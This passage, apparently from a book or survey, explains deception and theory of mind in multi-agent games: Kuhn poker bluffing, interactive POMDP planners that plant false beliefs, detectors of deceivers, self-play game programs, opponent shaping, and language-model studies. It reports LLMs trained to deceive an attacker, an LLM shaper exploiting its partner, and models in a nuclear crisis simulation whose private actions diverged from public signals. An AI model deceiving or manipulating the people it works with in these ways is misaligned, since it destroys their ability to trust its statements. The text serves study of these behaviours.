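Poker players also have to decide how often to bluff, and in 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The pack contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and get one card. The first player either bets another chip or checks, which means passing without betting. If the first player checks, the second can either check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins the pot. A player who faces a bet can call by adding a chip, and then the higher card wins, or fold and lose the chip already in the pot.

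One of the first player's best strategies is to check first with every card. The second player then always bets a king, which can't lose, and checks a queen, because the first player would call a bet only with a king. The first player always calls with a king and folds with a jack. The two remaining unknowns are how often the second player should bluff by betting a jack (b) and how often the first player should call with a queen (c).

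When the first player holds the queen and faces a bet, the other card is a king or a bluffing jack, in the ratio 1 to b. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling loses 2 to a king and wins 2 from a jack, for an average of (2b − 2)/(1 + b). Folding and calling are equally good when b is one third. The first player should always fold the queen if the second player bluffs less often than that, and always call if it bluffs more often.

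A similar calculation gives c. When the second player holds the jack, the first player is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. Checking loses 1 chip. Bluffing loses 2 against a king. Against a queen, it loses 2 if the first player calls and wins 1 otherwise. The average result of bluffing is (−2 + 1 − 3c)/2, which equals the −1 from checking when c is also one third.

With these frequencies, the first player's average result for each deal is:

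| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | 2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | 4/3 |
| King | Queen | 1 |

The six results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. It can bet a jack up to a third of the time, as long as it bets the king three times as often and calls more often with the queen, but its average loss stays the same.

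The second player could announce its bluffing rate without losing anything. Predicting an opponent's play helps only when the opponent departs from the right bluffing frequency. If the second player never bluffed, the first could break even by always folding its queen, and if the second bluffed with every jack, the first could win 1/6 of a chip per hand by always calling with its queen. Programs have since learned through training to bluff in full-sized poker, but the principle is the same as in Kuhn's game.

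### Planning through another agent's beliefs

Equilibrium play protects an agent without requiring it to model its particular opponent, but it passes up the chance to exploit that opponent's mistakes. The *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, is a planning framework for an agent that does model its opponent. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the full state of the world. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them as it observes things, and picks actions for their long-run reward. In the interactive version, the hidden state includes the other agent's type, which is what that agent wants, what it can perceive and what it believes. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent.

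An agent planning in this way goes through four steps:

1. It lists the types that the other agent might be and gives each a probability.
2. It works out how each type would act, by solving that type's planning problem from the type's own point of view.
3. After seeing the other agent's move, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. For each of its own possible moves, it simulates how the other agent's beliefs would change, what the other agent would do next, and what reward would follow.

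Manipulation appears at the fourth step. A move that lowers the planner's reward now can be worth making if it gives the other agent a false belief that raises the planner's reward later. The planner needs no separate instruction to deceive, because creating a false belief is another way to increase its reward.

The levels are nested, so a level 0 agent models a level −1 agent, a level 1 agent models a level 0 agent that is modelling a level −1 agent, and so on. In the strict version, a level k agent assumes that its partner is at exactly level k − 1. It can't represent a partner at its own level or above, because its model of that partner would have to contain a model of itself.

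Alon and colleagues first applied this to shopping. A buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and loses a point for each step. A seller watches, infers what the buyer likes and sets prices for a second purchase. The fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices. If a naive buyer walks eight steps for an apple, the seller can infer that the buyer values the apple at 8 or more and charge just under 8.

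A level 1 buyer foresees that the seller will infer its preferences from its choice. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9, the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5, and both sides choose without error. A naive buyer fetches the orange and gains 0.5. The seller then charges just under 9 for the next orange, and the buyer gains about 0.5 again, for a total of about 1. The level 1 buyer takes the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller now concludes only that the apple is worth more than 1 to the buyer, and its best prices are 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. The buyer then buys the orange and gains 4.75, for a total of 4.25.

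Alon and colleagues let their agents make some random mistakes, but their level 1 buyer still used the same ruse. When the apple was within about two steps, the buyer took it, whichever fruit it preferred. The level 2 seller therefore ignored the choice of a very close fruit and priced the two fruits equally, though it still treated a long walk as strong evidence of a real preference. A level 3 buyer had little room for further tricks and behaved much like the level 1 buyer.

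The seller's scepticism also leads it to disregard honest signals. When a naive buyer takes a nearby apple because it likes apples, a level 2 seller learns nothing from the choice. An agent that expects deception protects itself partly by discarding information, and it cannot discard only the false information.

### Posing as a random partner

A later study, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), used a game with more room for building up a false impression. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

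Some level −1 senders made offers at random. The others followed a rule: start at zero, offer more after a rejection and less after an acceptance, and never exceed a fixed limit. A level 0 receiver could usually tell the two kinds apart by the first offer. It rejected low offers from a sender that followed the rule, to push them up. It accepted any offer from a random sender that met the receiver's minimum, since rejecting one would not improve the next.

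A level 1 sender exploited this by posing as random. It opened with an offer of between 0.1 and 0.4, which a rule-follower would almost never make. Once the receiver concluded that the sender was random, the sender dropped to the lowest offer the receiver would take and stayed there. Like the patient saboteur, it behaved well early on, which let it exploit its partner later.

A level 0 receiver doesn't recognise the bluff even when the offers no longer look random, because it has no concept of a sender who pretends. If a random sender picks each of eleven possible offers with probability 1/11, a run of twelve identical offers is exactly as likely as any other particular run of twelve. Under Bayes' rule, the repetition is evidence against randomness only if the receiver is considering an alternative that predicts it better. In a 2026 version of the game, the sender pretending to be random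 kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

A level 2 receiver does have that concept. It recognized the impostor and deceived it in return, rejecting low offers as if its minimum were 0.35 when it would have accepted any positive amount. This raised the offers of a sender that wanted to keep at least half, but had little effect on a sender that was already more generous. The sender still did better than the receiver because the rules favour it, but by a smaller margin than before.

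### Too much depth

The same level 2 receiver does badly against simpler partners because it assumes that anything that looks random might be a trick. When Alon and colleagues paired it with a sender that really was random, it took five rounds on average to reach the right conclusion, compared with two for the level 0 receiver.

The level 2 receiver lost much more against the simple rule-follower. It considered only two kinds of sender, level 1 and random. A level 1 sender would have opened with a higher offer to look random, so when the rule-follower opened very low, the receiver concluded that the sender was random and accepted nearly everything. Since the rule-follower raises its offers only after a rejection, the offers stayed low. The receiver could have discovered its mistake by rejecting a few of them, but it had no reason to do so while it believed the sender was random.

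Alon and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism for paranoia. They argue that paranoia may come from applying too much theory of mind, though others have often attributed it to a lack of theory of mind. The simulations only partly support this argument. The slow recognition of a random sender looks like suspicion, but the larger loss came from a receiver that had given up on influencing its partner, which looks more like helplessness than fear of an enemy. All the agents were also programs, so the results show that reasoning too deeply can produce such behaviour, but not that it does so in people.

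The result depended on how noisy the agents' choices were. The agents chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's expected long-run reward and T is a "temperature" that makes choices more erratic as it rises. At the original temperature of 0.01, the deeper receiver mistook a random sender's choices for strategy. At 1.0, when all the agents chose erratically, it mistook a random sender for a fairly generous strategic one that made many mistakes. Erratic choices made the receiver suspicious only when it believed its partner could act precisely.

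Much of the harm arises because each agent models only the level directly below it. A level 2 receiver that assigned even a small probability to its partner being a rule-follower would soon recognize one. This remedy requires more computation because the agent must also simulate partners at every lower level. Teams of language-model agents show a related kind of over-suspicion, though they don't use this strict hierarchy.

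### Noticing what doesn't fit

Deeper reasoning isn't the only defence against a deeper opponent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, gave the shallow receiver a way to notice that something was wrong without having to understand the trick. (The symbol is the Hebrew letter aleph.) The method compares a partner's conduct with what each type on the agent's list would be expected to do, using two tests:

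- The first is whether the sequence of offers looks typical. The receiver simulates 200 sequences for each type and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well and random ones don't, so an impostor that makes the same offer over and over stands out.
- The second is whether the receiver has earned about as much as it should have. It compares its running total with the totals in simulated games against each type.

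If a type fails either test in any round, the receiver rules it out for good. Once it has ruled out every type on its list, it is facing an agent it can't model, so it switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, that policy is to reject every offer from then on. This hurts both sides and resembles the punish-forever rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The sender in these simulations knew exactly how the tests worked, so it planned around them by varying its offers and raising some to keep the receiver's total within bounds. But varying its offers to look random reduced its earnings. The reward test is the harder of the two to cheat, because a deceiver that keeps its victim's earnings near the expected level gives up most of what it wanted from the deception. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

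A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better result for the receiver, though. Without the check, the deceived receiver got about 0.1 per round. The best settings of the check doubled this when the sender was willing to keep only a small share. But a sender that insisted on keeping half set off the check early, which ended the trade and left the receiver with less than 0.1 under nearly all settings, even though the threat made deception unprofitable for the sender.

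False alarms are a more serious problem. When the sender was random, the check sometimes mistook it for an impostor, and the receiver then rejected every later offer. Even with loose settings, the receiver's average fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round, and with the tightest settings the chance of a false alarm over the game approached 100%. Alon and colleagues call the check too aggressive and suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded one. A milder response would also help, because one false alarm would no longer cause a permanent loss. The method also does not protect against a partner that behaves exactly as expected until the last moment, which was also the problem with the patient saboteur.

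The check did better in a second game, where the fallback was less destructive. Two players choose a row and a column at the same time for 12 rounds, and what one wins the other loses. Chance has picked one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may know which. In the first table, the row player gets:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |

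In both rows of the second table, left gives 0 and middle gives 4. Right gives −2 in the top row and 2 in the bottom row. The payoffs stay hidden until the end, so the column player can learn which table is in use only from the row player's moves.

Suppose the first table is in use. A simple row player chooses the top row, which has the higher average payoff. A level 0 column player infers the table from this and picks the middle column, which holds the row player to 0. A level 1 row player bluffs by opening with the bottom row, as if the second table were in use. The column player then picks left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. A level 2 column player calls the bluff by picking right, and wins 2 each time the row player chooses the bottom row. The row player can't model an opponent who sees through the bluff, so it treats these moves as random errors and continues as before.

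With the anomaly check, the row player noticed that its opponent's moves didn't fit. It fell back on the top row, which has the best worst case, a payoff of 0. The column player's best answer to that is the middle column, so both ended with 0. The bluffer went back to playing as an honest player would, which left the deeper opponent nothing to exploit. This fallback loses little in a game of pure conflict, but where both sides gain from trading, an agent that protects itself by refusing to deal also gives up what it would have gained from the trade.

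### When more depth pays

Simulations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues suggest that the first two orders of theory of mind bring most of the benefit. In competitive games such as rock, paper, scissors, their first-order agents beat opponents with no theory of mind and second-order agents beat first-order ones, but higher orders added little. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) relies on a finding of this kind to justify stopping at the second order. Second-order reasoning matters in hidden role games because whether a move exposes a traitor depends on what the others think the traitor knows. Acting on knowledge of where an important piece is hidden gives a player away if the others know the player can see it, but may look innocent if they don't.

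Deeper reasoning about another agent's reasoning can also help in negotiation, where both sides can gain from understanding each other. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes work by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents use theory of mind both to infer what the other side wants and to plan their own offers. An agent that correctly infers its partner's goals can propose a deal that suits them both, or one that exploits the partner.

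Stefan Sarkadi (2023) argued that deception drives agents towards deeper theory of mind, in an arms race between deceivers and those who try to see through them. Alon contrasts this with his own finding that deeper theory of mind can harm the agent that has it. The two results are compatible, since assuming the opposite of what they are told helps receivers when the population is full of liars but hurts them when senders are honest.

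A reasonable objection is that a few levels suffice in practice. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to a depth of 1.6 levels on average, and in their own shopping game the level 3 buyer gained little over the level 1 buyer. Deeper reasoning also requires much more computation, because an agent at level k that considers M possible models of its partner has to solve about M^k planning problems. With three models, that means about 9 problems at level 2 and 243 at level 5.

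The objection holds only if opponents also stop reasoning early. A receiver that always stops at level 2 loses every time to a level 3 sender that knows where it stops, and an average of 1.6 levels is consistent with some people going further. The receiver can respond without reasoning another level deeper, by randomizing its choices or watching for inconsistent conduct.

Choosing the right depth of reasoning about another agent may matter more than being able to reason very deeply. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) treats this choice as a separate step, in which an agent decides whether and how deeply to reason about another mind before inferring anything about it.

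An agent that is unsure how many levels deep its partner reasons can also average over the possibilities. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 70% chance that a sender is honest, a 20% chance that it is a liar and a 10% chance that it is a double-bluffer. Honest senders and double-bluffers both tell the truth, so the message has an 80% chance of being true and the receiver should believe it. Considering further levels would change that decision only if it lowered the probability below one half.

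## How training can teach an agent to expect deception

The agents in the coast and shopping games could allow for a liar only because somebody had listed the kinds of partner they might meet. Training can teach an agent to expect deception without such a list. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself. When one copy finds a bluff that works, the others lose to it until they learn to counter it.

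In regret minimization, the program calculates after each round how much more or less each available choice would have earned than the mixture of choices it used. This difference is the choice's regret. The program keeps a running total of each choice's regret, and in the next round it picks choices in proportion to their totals, counting negative totals as zero.

### One update by hand

Kuhn's three-card poker, where the right rates of bluffing and calling were both one third, is small enough to follow on paper. We can fix the easy decisions by having the first player always check and the second player always bet a king. That leaves two decisions, whether the second player bets a jack and whether the first player calls a bet with a queen. Each starts with a 50% chance of being yes.

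A second player with a jack is equally likely to face a queen or a king. Checking loses 1 chip. Betting loses 2 against a king and, if an opponent with a queen calls half the time, an average of 0.5 against a queen, so it loses 1.25 overall. Checking half the time and betting the other half loses 1.125 on average. Betting therefore has a regret of −0.125 and checking a regret of +0.125.

For the queen, the method weights each case by how likely the other player was to produce it. The other player holds a king half the time and always bets with it, so that case has a weight of 0.5. They hold a jack just as often but bet with it only half the time, so that case has a weight of 0.25. Calling scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, and folding scores 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75. The mixture scores −0.625, so the regret is +0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding.

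Since only positive totals count, both players overreact in the second round. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Round | Second player bets a jack | First player calls with a queen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 80% | 0% |

Once the bluffing stops, calling loses money, so the player holding the queen learns to fold, which makes bluffing profitable again. The rates keep swinging, but their averages over all rounds approach one third. Total regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. When one player's gain is the other's loss and both have little regret per round, neither could gain much by switching strategies against the other's average play, so their averages are close to an equilibrium.

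Nobody gave either player a model of the other. The second player starts bluffing because the first has been folding queens, and the first will start calling because the second has been betting with jacks. The first player then acts as if it expected bluffs, which satisfies the behavioural claim, but we can explain this without supposing that it has any beliefs about another mind.

### From poker to Stratego

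Versions of this method carried over to full-sized poker. DeepStack reached expert level at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, Libratus beat top professionals at the same game, and Pluribus reached a superhuman level with several players at the table in 2019. These programs relied on reworking the game around what everybody can see, which takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands. Stratego, a board wargame in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the enemy's flag, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Opponents learn a piece's identity only when it fights, so a player can advance a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

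DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned an approximate equilibrium through self-play, without searching ahead during a game. According to The Decoder, this took about 5.5 billion simulated games, during which DeepNash learned to bluff and to sacrifice pieces to uncover information. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among players on Gravon, an online games platform.

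Its successor, Ataraxos, is much stronger. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe how it chooses a move:

1. A "belief network", trained on the program's own games, guesses the enemy's hidden pieces from what has happened so far.
2. The program draws possible arrangements from these guesses.
3. It plays each candidate move forward from those arrangements, with itself on both sides.
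4. It shifts its choice towards the moves that did best, but still picks partly at random.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Its training took 163 million games, about a thirtieth of the earlier program's total, and cost a few thousand dollars. Hidden information no longer seems to be a major obstacle where a fast simulator exists. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for another game with hidden information in a week on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

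It is unclear how much of this skill would help an agent that works with others. The belief network is the part of Ataraxos closest to an expectation of deception, but it models the hidden pieces of opponents that play like Ataraxos, so it allows for only as many bluffs as the program itself would make. The designers tried to make the program cope with unfamiliar human play, but it doesn't adjust to individual opponents, and Niemeijer knew this before the series began. The training population also matters. When the designers replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones in an experiment, the program played far worse, in part because it had learned bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces.

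This does little harm in a two-player game of pure conflict, where equilibrium play protects the program against any opponent. That protection disappears with more players, or when the players' interests partly overlap. The skill is also specific to one game. Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to Barrage, a shorter variant of Stratego, but built a separate program for it. And because a Stratego player has no reason to rely on the opponent, a bluff is deception but not betrayal, and the program gets no practice in deciding whom to trust.

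### When the sides are hidden

Sokota and colleagues also trained programs for Hanabi, in which all players are on one team, and for the card game *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. Everybody in those games knows who is on whose side, but in hidden-role games such as Avalon, some players don't. The learners in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* were therefore in a position much closer to that of the writer and its tester.

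Reinforcement learning can teach an agent caution, but how much depends on how common traitors were in training. Suppose that accepting a stranger's help gains 1 point if the stranger is loyal and loses 3 if not. If one stranger in three is a traitor, accepting loses a third of a point on average, so an agent that can't tell loyal strangers from traitors learns to refuse. If it then moves to a workplace where only one in twenty is a traitor, accepting would gain 0.8 points on average, but the agent keeps refusing. It may never discover the mistake, because an agent that always refuses help doesn't see the results of accepting it.

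An agent that learns from others' behavior can do better, as DeepRole did when it inferred who the spies were from votes and missions. But it still started from a rate of betrayal set by the game's rules, and agents outside games aren't given that rate.

### A defender trained as a double agent

In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained language models to deceive a partner they know is hostile. For example, the attacker wants to find out which team Diana works in. Both sides know the company's divisions, departments and teams, and the attacker may already know that she is in the Operations division. The defending model knows Diana's exact job but not how much the attacker knows. Its task is to convince the attacker that a wrong answer is correct.

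If the defender names a team outside Operations, an attacker who knows her division will catch the lie. The attacker, a language model, starts with a trust score of 5, lowers it when answers are evasive or inconsistent, and ends the conversation when it reaches zero. A good defender therefore has to find out what the attacker knows before lying.

Xiao and colleagues used two rewards, each worth 0 or 1 at the end of a conversation:

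- The fooling reward is 1 if the attacker declares success while holding a false belief about the target, and has learned nothing true that it didn't know before.
- The theory-of-mind reward is 1 if the defender correctly estimates what the attacker knew at the start. Another language model judges this, using the dialogue and the notes that the defender writes to itself before each reply.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 225 scenarios and tested it on 75 others. In the hard scenarios, where the attacker began with some knowledge, the untrained model fooled the attacker 13.2% of the time. The fooling reward alone raised this to 34.4%. It also raised the share of all conversations in which the defender correctly estimated the attacker's knowledge, from 36.0% to 49.0%. The theory-of-mind reward alone raised fooling to 40.6%, even though it didn't reward fooling,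 and both rewards together raised it to 42.4%. Gemini 3 Pro, with instructions to reason about the attacker's beliefs but no special training, fooled the attacker 34.4% of the time in the hard scenarios. It did better than the trained model when the easy scenarios were included (57.8% against 51.3%).

On the hard scenarios, rewarding defenders for understanding the attacker improved their ability to fool it more than rewarding them for fooling it did. The prompt already told every defender to mislead the attacker, so defenders could use any improvement in understanding to do that. The advantage of combining the rewards is less certain because the evidence for it comes from three training runs.

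The best evidence that understanding matters comes from an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues told an untrained defender what the attacker knew. Its success rate in hard scenarios rose from 16.7% to 59.4%. Even with perfect information, it failed about two times in five, another example of the gap between "literal" and "functional" theory of mind.

They then tested the defenders against attackers that none of them had met in training. The "cross-examiner" asks the same thing from several angles. The "deception-aware" attacker has hints about tricks that a defender might use. The "bluffing" attacker has the same hints and also pretends to know things it doesn't. The figures are percentages of hard scenarios in which the defender succeeded:

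| Attacker | Untrained | Fooling reward | Theory-of-mind reward | Both rewards | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 34.4 | 40.6 | 42.4 | 34.4 |
| Cross-examiner | 15.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 31.2 | 35.4 |
| Deception-aware | 16.7 | 40.6 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Bluffing | 19.8 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 34.4 | 20.8 |

The training transfers, since every trained defender beats the untrained one in every row, but which reward works best depends on the attacker. Xiao and colleagues say that stronger attackers consistently reduce the fooling rate, but the defender trained only to fool did better against the bluffing attacker than against the original.

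Training made the model better at deceiving, but not much better at noticing when it was being deceived. The bluffing attacker is the best test of whether a defender can learn to expect deception, and the results were poor. The defender trained with both rewards estimated the original attacker's knowledge correctly in 58.7% of conversations, but the bluffer's in only 28.7%. Training directly against the bluffer didn't help. That defender was right in 25.3% of conversations, compared with 22.7% for the untrained model, and in hard scenarios it fooled the bluffer no more often than the defender trained against the original attacker did.

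The defender also never had to decide whether its partner was hostile. Xiao and colleagues assume that the partner always is, and suggest that a separate filter could first sort attackers from ordinary users. If the filter mistook an honest person for an attacker, the defender would lie fluently to that person.

### Why independent learners end in defection

Most shared work mixes common and opposed interests, and here plain reinforcement learning tends to fail in another way. Suppose two learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, whatever happened before. The agent's average payoff per round is

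1 + 4y − x − xy.

Raising x slightly changes the agent's payoff at a rate of −(1 + y), which is negative for every y, so the learning procedure lowers x. The partner's procedure lowers y for the same reason, and they end up with 1 point each. Either player's payoff would rise at a rate of at least 3 if the other cooperated more, but each procedure adjusts only its own player's behaviour and treats the other player as part of the environment.

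In a repeated game, the players could escape by reciprocating. Let r be the difference between how often the agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated and how often it does so after a defection. At r = 0 the agent ignores the partner's last move, and at r = 1 it plays tit for tat. Suppose both players currently cooperate half the time. If the partner cooperates a little more, it loses at a rate of 1.5 directly. But the agent then also cooperates more, by a factor of r, and each unit of this is worth 3.5 to the partner. The partner's payoff changes at a rate of

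3.5r − 1.5,

which is positive when r is above 3/7. A partner that learns against a sufficiently reciprocal agent will learn to cooperate.

An ordinary learner has no incentive to become reciprocal. If the partner's cooperation rate stays at one half, raising r without changing the agent's overall cooperation rate does not change the agent's payoff. Reciprocity would benefit the agent only after the partner had learned from it. The incentive to defect, however, is immediate, and once both players defect nearly always, there is hardly any cooperation left to reciprocate.

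Language models trained this way also end up defecting. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with each copy trained for its own reward. Every pair ended in mutual defection, with each player earning 1.00 point per round.

### Learning to shape a partner

Opponent shaping adds what the ordinary learner leaves out, namely the effect of its own behaviour on what the partner learns. The first well-known method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let a be the agent's parameters and b the partner's, and let U and W be their expected payoffs. An ordinary agent changes a to increase U(a, b). A LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to take a learning step of its own,

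Δb = η ∂W/∂b,

where η is the size of the step, and tries to increase U(a, b + Δb) instead. This adds a term to its update:

η × (∂U/∂b) × (∂²W/∂a∂b).

The middle factor is how much the agent gains if the partner's behaviour changes. The last is how much the agent can change the direction in which the partner learns.

In the example, let r be the agent's parameter, starting at zero, and b the partner's cooperation rate. Each unit of extra cooperation from the partner is worth 3.5 to the agent, and each unit of r adds 3.5 to the partner's incentive to cooperate. Multiplying these two values by the learning rate η gives the extra term, 12.25η, which the ordinary update lacks. The agent becomes more reciprocal because doing so will teach its partner to cooperate. When LOLA agents played each other, they arrived at tit for tat, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes among its examples of learning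 programs that rediscovered known strategies by themselves.

LOLA requires the agent to know its partner's learning rule, relies on second derivatives that are noisy to estimate, and looks only one learning step ahead. Later methods remove some of these limitations. M-FOS, from 2022, trains an outer learner to choose how an inner one plays and rewards it over many of the partner's updates, so it can learn to shape the partner's behavior without a model of how the partner learns.

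Another, Advantage Alignment, replaces the second derivatives with a simple product. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) writes out the formula, which for two players is

adjusted advantage = own advantage + βγ × (own past advantages, discounted) × (partner's advantage).

An "advantage" is how much better a move is than the player's average in that situation, and βγ is a weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5, and a defection would give the agent 1 point and take 3 from the partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the defection scores 1 + 0.5 × 2 × (−3) = −2, and training discourages it. If they add up to −2, it scores +4, and training encourages it. The agent learns to treat its partner well when its own past advantages are positive overall and to hurt the partner when they are negative.

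Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted shaping to language models by giving one of the two players, the shaper, a running count of past outcomes and updating that player only after its partner had been updated several times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper then earned 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. The partner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, but it never learned to. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally let it decline. Partners that were more cooperative at the start ended up earning less.

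The same method can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but either can settle for hunting a hare alone. Independent learners settled for hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 points, while a shaper and its partner each got 3.96. These experiments used a single small model that made each move with one word, so they don't show how shaping would work between agents that can talk to each other.

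If shapers exploit ordinary learners, what happens when everybody is a shaper? Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that mutual exploitation can turn into cooperation. Their agents spent half their games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which. The argument has three steps, and they tested each one:

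1. An agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to work out during a game whom it is facing, and to adapt.
2. An adaptable agent is open to extortion. A new learner trained against it found a way to play that made cooperating the agent's best reply, and took the larger share.
3. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthens this.

Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. So did agents that were told what partner they faced at the start of each game, by receiving either a fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a label for another learner. Because the second group didn't have to find out about their partners, they didn't become adaptable, and other agents couldn't pressure them into cooperating. The third step is the weakest, because with a standard learning algorithm some pairs of extortioners moved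 towards cooperation and later fell back into defection.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to discover the learning rule itself. Their rule, DUOS, uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs, not its partner's parameters or rewards. It ranked first on average against established shaping methods in a tournament of five games, and also ranked first when playing itself. The self-play result is less surprising because training credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs, which gave DUOS a direct incentive to raise its copy's payoff that a self-interested agent wouldn't have. In a later stage of training, Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new opponents to exploit the current rule and added them to the mix. That seems a sensible way to prepare an agent for manipulation, as long as the exploiters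 it meets later resemble the ones it trained with.

### Foresight or manipulation?

A shaper does something that resembles anticipating betrayal. In the worked example, a LOLA agent that isn't yet reciprocal calculates that its partner's next learning step will be towards defection, and acts before the partner takes that step. But it also uses the forecast to try to change what the partner will do.

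Ward and colleagues' test for intention fits this case well. Under the test, an agent intends an effect if it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already been in place. If an evaluator fixes the partner's behaviour so that the partner can't learn, the step size η is zero, the extra term vanishes, and the LOLA agent loses its reason to reciprocate, which was to influence the partner.

Whether this counts as manipulation in a bad sense depends on what the partner learns. A partner that learns from a tit-for-tat player that cooperation brings higher rewards has learned something true, and deception requires a false belief. The language-model shaper is a harder case because it kept its partner cooperating and then withdrew its own cooperation. If the partner's training had given it reason to expect cooperation in return, this looks like betrayal, even though the shaper made no promise.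 The shaper's objective does not distinguish between the two cases, because the term that rewards influence applies whether the partner gains or loses.

Shaping is also little use against the betrayals that are hardest to foresee. LOLA predicts how a partner's behavior will change as it learns from its rewards. A saboteur that has already decided to spoil one particular job isn't learning from the agent's conduct, so LOLA has no learning to predict or shape.

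## How language models respond when others may lie

DeepNash and Ataraxos learned to expect bluffs by playing huge numbers of games against themselves. A language model usually enters a game of deception without such practice or any training against its current opponent. It can draw on the many examples of lying and betrayal in its training text and on the record of the current match. Several groups have tested how well such models predict what an unreliable opponent will do.

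### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The leaders chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these actions from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. On every turn, each model went through three steps:

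1. It assessed the situation, including how far the opponent's actions had matched its words.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action and gave its confidence as high, medium or low.
3. It issued a public signal of what it would do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match.

Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

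In the table, a positive bias means opponents were more aggressive than the model predicted. The wins exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Average forecast error, open-ended games | Bias | Wins, open-ended games | Wins, games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

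Payne considers the models generally accurate, but an error of 85 points is hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Major conventional operations are 80 points above a return to the starting line near the bottom of the scale, while two kinds of nuclear threat near the top are 100 points apart. The models also faced different opponents, so their errors are only roughly comparable.

### Reliable at low stakes

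Claude's signals were a good guide to its actions only while the stakes were low:

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (over 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, much as the informant does in Sobel's model of credibility. The opponents failed to adapt, although the pattern was visible in the records they received.

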